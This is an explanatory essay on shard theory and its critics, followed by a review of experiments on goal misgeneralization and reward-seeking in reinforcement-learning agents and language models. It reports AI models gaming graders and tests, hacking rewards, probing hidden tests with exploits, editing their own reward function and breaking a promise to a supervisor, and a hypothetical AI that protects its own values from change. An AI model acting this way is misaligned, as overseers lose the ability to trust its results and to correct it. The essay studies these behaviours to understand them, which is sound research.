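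Turner's evidence that others hadn't understood is harder to assess, because nobody else can check it. He said that a senior researcher had made the mistake in private correspondence and acknowledged it, and that another respected researcher had apparently made it too after discussing the essay with him. Turner told Hubinger that these experiences mattered more to him than who had said what in old posts, and that he was worried about the situation more than about credit. His examples show that some experts made the mistake, but not how many.

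Van Merwijk offered a less flattering explanation. In his account, someone has an idea and explains it badly. A second person misses it, later works it out, writes a new explanation and concludes that the first one never contained the idea. A third person then does the same with the second person's explanation. Van Merwijk thought Turner was probably the second person. Turner had complained that some people kept making the mistake after he had explained it to them, and van Merwijk pointed out that this meant Turner's explanation had failed with them too. The same thing had happened to van Merwijk, who had expected readers of the 2019 paper to stop worrying about certain wireheading scenarios, but many hadn't.

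This account fits what both men reported, and it implies that readers' failure to understand an idea is poor evidence that the idea is new. If many readers missed the point in Turner's essay, where he stated it outright, they could just as easily have missed it in an earlier text.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, later gave a talk at an alignment workshop. According to Turner, Bengio confidently said that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. Turner questioned him, talked to him afterwards and sent him the essay, but Bengio still disagreed. One commenter suggested that Bengio had meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant that the trained agents themselves maximise reward, though he found Bengio's later clarifications hard to reconcile with the slides.

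Turner cited the episode as proof that prominent researchers still made the mistake. But a researcher might understand that reward only updates the network and still predict that the updates will produce an agent that wants reward. Christiano objected to the essay on these grounds. Turner's complaint is much stronger against people who think reward is the agent's goal by definition than against those who have an argument for expecting training to make it the goal.

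### The cost of new words

The harshest criticism of shard theory's originality came from a reviewer of the main essay, apparently Jan Kulveit, who traced most of the theory's true claims to predictive processing and active inference. He accepted that most of the theory was at least approximately true, but wrote that "almost none of the claims which are true are original". He thought the claims that seemed new, such as the one about the genome, were usually somewhat confused.

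Kulveit's own 2018 essay belongs to the literature he thought shard theory had repeated, so he was not a neutral judge. He named research fields but didn't match particular claims to particular texts. But other texts contain much of the precedent he wanted, even where active inference offers none, as with the reward claim.

More specifically, Kulveit complained that the vocabulary hides related research. Someone who learns the theory in terms of "shards" won't know to search for work on habits, action selection or active inference. A psychologist who could help may not recognise the subject, and an alignment researcher may spend months rediscovering a known result. Kulveit thought the community's incentives made this worse, because a writer gets more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to existing research. Lawrence Chan had also called for shard theorists to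 engage more with psychology.

The connections between shard theory and earlier research were easy to make once someone knew the vocabulary of both. Turner learned of Bernheim's article from a reader, and another reader pointed out the theory's resemblance to research on lampreys. The main essay left out learned reinforcers, but by 2023 Pope was describing them to Filan using the behavioural scientists' term.

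Kulveit also saw advantages in the new words. He thought that short, memorable names had helped the theory reach a wider audience, and that its popularity had led some people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values. By the time of his review, he thought people probably needed to know the basics of shard theory to follow many discussions.

Turner later agreed with part of the criticism. He called the essay on reward the most important post he had written in 2022, but regretted getting carried away with in-group terminology, which he thought had limited its reach. His terms and the older ones were meant to prevent the same confusion, but both confused some readers. Van Merwijk said that he and his colleagues had introduced "base" and "mesa" to distinguish two optimisers, and he found Turner's phrase "the" optimization target less clear. Ngo disliked the essay's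 title because it implies that there is only one optimization target.

### Who acted on it

Turner had told readers to treat any argument that assumed trained agents would pursue reward as suspect until they had checked it. Ngo asked whether the essay led to any specific disagreement with a recent account of AI risk by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studied how training might produce dangerous systems. Turner had considered going through Cotra's work for disagreements, but decided that offering a new way of thinking would make people less defensive than listing their mistakes. This left readers to work out the consequences themselves. Shah said he disagreed somewhat with Cotra for similar reasons.

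Others had acted on the idea before Turner wrote about it. Van Merwijk said he had long been telling people not to expect wireheading in general unless the training environment offered an opportunity for it. He had done this mostly outside LessWrong, which would explain why Turner hadn't noticed.

The argument over priority also affected what Turner did next. A critic later described shard theory as basically the usual view among machine-learning researchers, that networks are just sets of heuristics. The critic also complained that its supporters had neglected how rational agents emerge from shards. Turner replied that in the usual view, networks are collections of shallow statistical rules, whereas he was interested in how simple influences combine and gradually build intelligence.

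He also explained why he had stopped publishing much of the theory. He had burned out before getting past the introductory material, and had felt "gaslit" by people who said that everyone already knew the idea, or that they had invented it long ago, but who didn't seem to understand it. He hadn't been getting many of his intuitions across, and theoretical progress seemed less important while he had no experimental confirmation that real systems develop several shards. He decided to look for results in trained networks instead.

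Pope's AXRP interview suggests that the theory changed his expectations more than his methods. He had become more optimistic that ordinary training could produce good values, and he disagreed with people who dismissed OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback as "fake" alignment research. Filan asked why shard theorists weren't then trying to make AI training resemble a human childhood. Pope replied that current training was already quite similar to human learning, and that some of the remaining differences were safer to keep. A person can adopt a new moral philosophy just by thinking, without anyone else noticing, while the language models he was discussing changed their weights only when developers trained them.

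Pope's own project was a tool for comparing a model before and after further training, to find changes that nobody had thought to look for, such as a new fondness for geese. A researcher could want such a tool without accepting shard theory. Pope himself said that someone persuaded by shard theory ends up in much the same position as many other researchers who try to align existing kinds of AI.

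## Experiments on trained neural networks

When Turner looked for shards in trained networks, some suitable networks already existed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had described them in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), more than a year before the first shard theory essays. These networks played simple video games well but pursued something other than what their designers rewarded.

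### Coins, corners and keys

In one of the games, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the network generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, because the network kept its skills in the new levels but used them to get to the wrong place. The coin still had some influence, since the network missed it less often than would an agent that couldn't see the coin and touched it only by accident.

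A maze game gave similar results. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. In another version, the network earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When the maze instead held a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, so it apparently responded more to colour than to shape.

The last game rewarded the network for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When there were two keys for every chest, the network usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

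Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the network much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to train an agent to find them anywhere.

These results fit the 2019 account of learned goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which training can produce an objective that only correlated with reward during training. The connection is direct, since Hubinger came up with the maze task, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also notes. The results fit shard theory just as well, but they don't test Turner's prediction that agents won't pursue reward, because the games offered no way to get the reward without reaching the coin or the cheese.

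The networks had an actor and a critic, like the models of the brain described earlier. In the coin game, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a particular location. This difference fits less well with the idea of a single learned goal.

### A mouse that sometimes wants the cheese

Turner supervised a closer study of one of the maze networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million parameters, trained on 100,000 mazes. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares of each maze, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. The network's input is a small picture of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps.

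When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using only three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner and to the fork, with distance from the fork measured both in steps and in a straight line.

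The straight-line distance is the most interesting of these. The behaviour of a system that simply maximised discounted reward would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. If the cheese were twelve steps away in two mazes, but just behind a wall in one of them, such a system would treat both the same. The mouse, however, is more likely to go for the cheese behind the wall. Turner had used shard theory to propose looking for this effect before the project began, so it is a successful prediction.

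Another prediction failed. The team expected the mouse to be less likely to go to the cheese when the fork was far from the corner, because such a place is less like the ones where the mouse had earned its rewards. This distance had the expected effect when considered alone, but the effect reversed when they controlled for the other distances, and they couldn't explain why.

How much of the successful prediction was new depends on which ancestor it is compared with. The 2019 account doesn't cover visual closeness. But Guttman and Kalish's pigeons pecked less the more a light differed from the one that had earned them food, so a psychologist who knew that experiment could have guessed that cheese near the old corner would attract the mouse most. The straight-line effect also has a more mundane possible explanation. This kind of network processes neighbouring parts of a picture together, so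 things that look close might influence each other regardless of the history of reward.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that had high values wherever the cheese was.

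To check this, they replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore mostly carry information about the cheese's location, along with a little about something else.

The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network by hand. Setting a number in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, especially near the usual route to the corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

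In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse was moving. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. A similar adjustment drew it towards the corner, and the two adjustments could be combined without interfering with each other.

A commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation and not just its belief about where the cheese is. I think it is better read as a belief. Someone who wants juice will also change direction if you change their belief about where the juice is. Subtracting the cheese signal often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it did not change how often the mouse went for the cheese, which makes sense if the mouse could already see it.

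So the channels are features that a pull towards cheese uses, and nobody has isolated the pull itself. The evidence for several contextual goals comes mainly from the mouse's behaviour. This evidence is fairly good, because the mouse moves competently towards either destination and the distances partly predict which one it chooses. But it doesn't exclude a single complicated goal that gives cheese more weight when the cheese is near.

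The study also doesn't test the bidding claim, which requires a shared planner, because this network probably doesn't plan. The mouse doesn't contradict Hubinger and colleagues either, because they had set aside networks that don't search through options. But it does show that a network can have something like competing goals without being an optimiser in their sense, which is closer to what Pope and Turner had in mind.

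### Training an AI to want diamonds

Redirecting a finished network is easier than deciding in advance what it will value. Turner's most detailed version of the design claim is a 2022 proposal for training an AI to make diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much simpler to describe. In Turner's story the AI may even kill everyone, as long as it cares about diamonds and makes plenty of them. The training goes roughly like this:

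1. The AI learns about the world by predicting text, images and other data, and then by imitating people, some of whom are looking for diamonds.
2. Trainers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. This happens early, before it knows enough about its training to behave well just for show.
3. The tasks get harder, from walking to solving mazes and winning at chess, and each success brings the AI near a diamond.
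4. Trainers offer it gambles, such as two diamonds for certain or an even chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average.
5. Eventually the AI understands its own training. It sees that losing interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it protects that interest.

Turner expected the AI to also develop shards for power, games, human approval and reward. He thought the diamond shard would end up strongest because diamonds were present every time the AI was rewarded, whereas a habit that helps with chess is strengthened only during chess. He also thought that a diamond shard already earning reward would leave rival influences little to gain. He described this as a story he found plausible rather than a forecast.

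Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the original diamond problem came from, thought the plan would fail in several places. He argued that rewards for approaching diamonds don't teach an AI to think, and that once the tasks require thinking, the rewards will also strengthen goals about understanding the world or using memory well. In his view, even if the AI does acquire something like an interest in diamonds, the interest may actually be in glittering things, cut stones or being near diamonds.

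Soares worried mainly about what happens when the AI reflects on its own values. Many people couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one at a time but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones, and the strength of each feeling doesn't determine which. Soares found nothing in Turner's story to show that the AI's desire for diamonds would prevail in a similar conflict between values. He added that MIRI's problem was to build an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, so an AI that makes some diamonds among its other projects wouldn't solve it.

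In the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner asked why the AI would care only about being near diamonds and not also about the diamonds themselves. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, and thought this was one of the most likely ways the plan would fail. He thought fairly simple changes to the training would probably fix it.

The coin experiments give both Turner and Soares some support. Placing a few coins randomly fixed the problem, as Turner would hope, but only because the researchers knew which two things the network was confusing. The yellow gem is more like Soares's case, since a designer who cared about shape would first have to realise that the network might be learning colour. None of these networks can reflect on its values, so Soares's main objection remains untested.

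Pope had a different argument for copying human development. He told AXRP that someone who wants to reproduce a painting can photograph it or paint another one. The photograph is more accurate in what the camera records, but a second painting will also reproduce some of the texture and smell of the paint without anyone asking for them. Human values may have important features that nobody has thought to specify, so he would rather copy the process that produced those values. Filan pointed out that it is much easier to get a good camera than to learn to paint.

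### What a language model learns from its rewards

More recent experiments have tested whether developers can influence the goals language models learn. The results loosely support the design claim, because the choice of data, prompts and rewards clearly matters. They are much weaker evidence that developers can predict the outcome.

Reward models are networks that score answers during training. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model on documents about 52 errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit 47 of those errors. The model also exploited the other five. Apparently it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, as the researchers intended.

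In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about reward hacking (ways to earn reward without doing what the designer intended) and trained it in some of the environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. Learning to hack the rewards led to serious misbehaviour of other kinds. This counts against a simple reading of the context claim, because the rewards affected behaviour well beyond the circumstances in which the model had received them.

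Developers can change this with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The reward is the same, but the model no longer earns it by going against instructions. In terms of Turner's pizza example, credit assignment strengthens different thoughts. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), inoculation prompting partly prevents the wider misbehaviour, though the model may still generalise in undesirable ways. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and others, in which training against covert misbehaviour generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

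### Hacking a reward and wanting it

Turner distinguished two kinds of reward hacking in reply to the many people who took it as proof that he had been wrong about reward. In the first kind, a model may find an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In the second, it may try to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner's prediction was about the second kind, and he thinks nearly all known cases are of the first.

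Turner's best evidence is an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards editing its own reward function. Claude edited it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A critic answered that language models hack their rewards because reward is what they optimise. But the hacking alone can't show this, because a model optimising for passing tests would hard-code the expected answers just as a model optimising for reward would.

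A model's reasoning does not always reveal whether it is thinking about the grader. Højmark and colleagues give an example where it does, from a version of o3, an OpenAI model, that had been through reinforcement learning but no safety training. A user asks for an odd number, while other text in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even ones. The model notices this and answers 4, as OpenAI also reports. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of the model discussed the grader in about 30 per cent of transcripts. Some models track graders without mentioning them. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A model's actions can also show that it is paying attention to the grader. In June 2026 METR, an organisation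 that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests.

Turner doesn't consider a model's statements about reward decisive evidence that it pursues reward for its own sake. A model may write "to get higher reward" to mean "to do well", or because its training text describes AI systems talking that way. It may also pursue reward as a means to something else. Direct tests have the opposite problem, because they can miss a model's pursuit of reward. One model that Højmark and colleagues tested chose the user's preference over the grader's, but its stated reason was that graders would reward that choice.

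### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues avoided these problems by changing the model's beliefs through training instead of stating those beliefs in the prompt. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and its leadership prefers another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If the model cares about the grader, each copy should write in the style it believes the grader prefers.

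The documents have to include both preferences, because in early trials that mentioned only one party, models assumed that other parties wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, because a model could imitate the description. Anthropic had used documents that did describe AI behavior in an earlier experiment, where one set described a Claude that never hacks rewards and another described a Claude that often does.

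The method was tested on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

Then they applied it to o3 at four stages of its reinforcement learning. Over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader grew as training went on, whether its rival was the users, the leadership or an invented EU law. The balance between those three changed much less. In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without it. This time the documents were about honesty:

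| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. A test about falsifying reports showed the same pattern.

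Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training increased the average effect of the grader's supposed preference on coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 results all come from one training run, and most come from short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain in two of the four main coding tests. The extra training could also have changed the models in ways nobody checked, but it's hard to see why such side effects would make the grader in particular more influential as training went on.

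These experiments are the strongest evidence so far against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a minor value. Turner had noted that nobody had good data on models that choose actions for the reward but don't tamper with it, and the experiments provided some. They don't meet Turner's conditions for admitting that the prediction failed. Ordinary training would have to produce a model that chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 model broke its promise in order to finish the task, and it didn't tamper with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal.

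The results are still a problem for the reasoning behind the diamond proposal. Turner expected the diamond shard to become dominant because diamonds were present at every reward, but in o3's training the one thing common to every task was a grader, and working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them. Turner had also expected values that form early to keep later ones from gaining much influence, whereas the grader's influence on o3 kept growing. A shard theorist could fairly say that nobody had tried to give o3 a strong early value, and that it had been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning began.

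Hubinger and colleagues left open whether a learned objective might be reward, so their account is compatible with a model that follows its grader. Shard theory can explain such a model as having a grader shard, and would then predict that the shard is most active in situations like those in which graders scored the model. Højmark and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained mainly on programming may think about graders when it writes code and much less when it chats, which would be unexpected if the model had a single global objective. Their evidence comes mostly from programming tasks, although the test about falsifying reports suggests that the grader's influence isn't limited to code.
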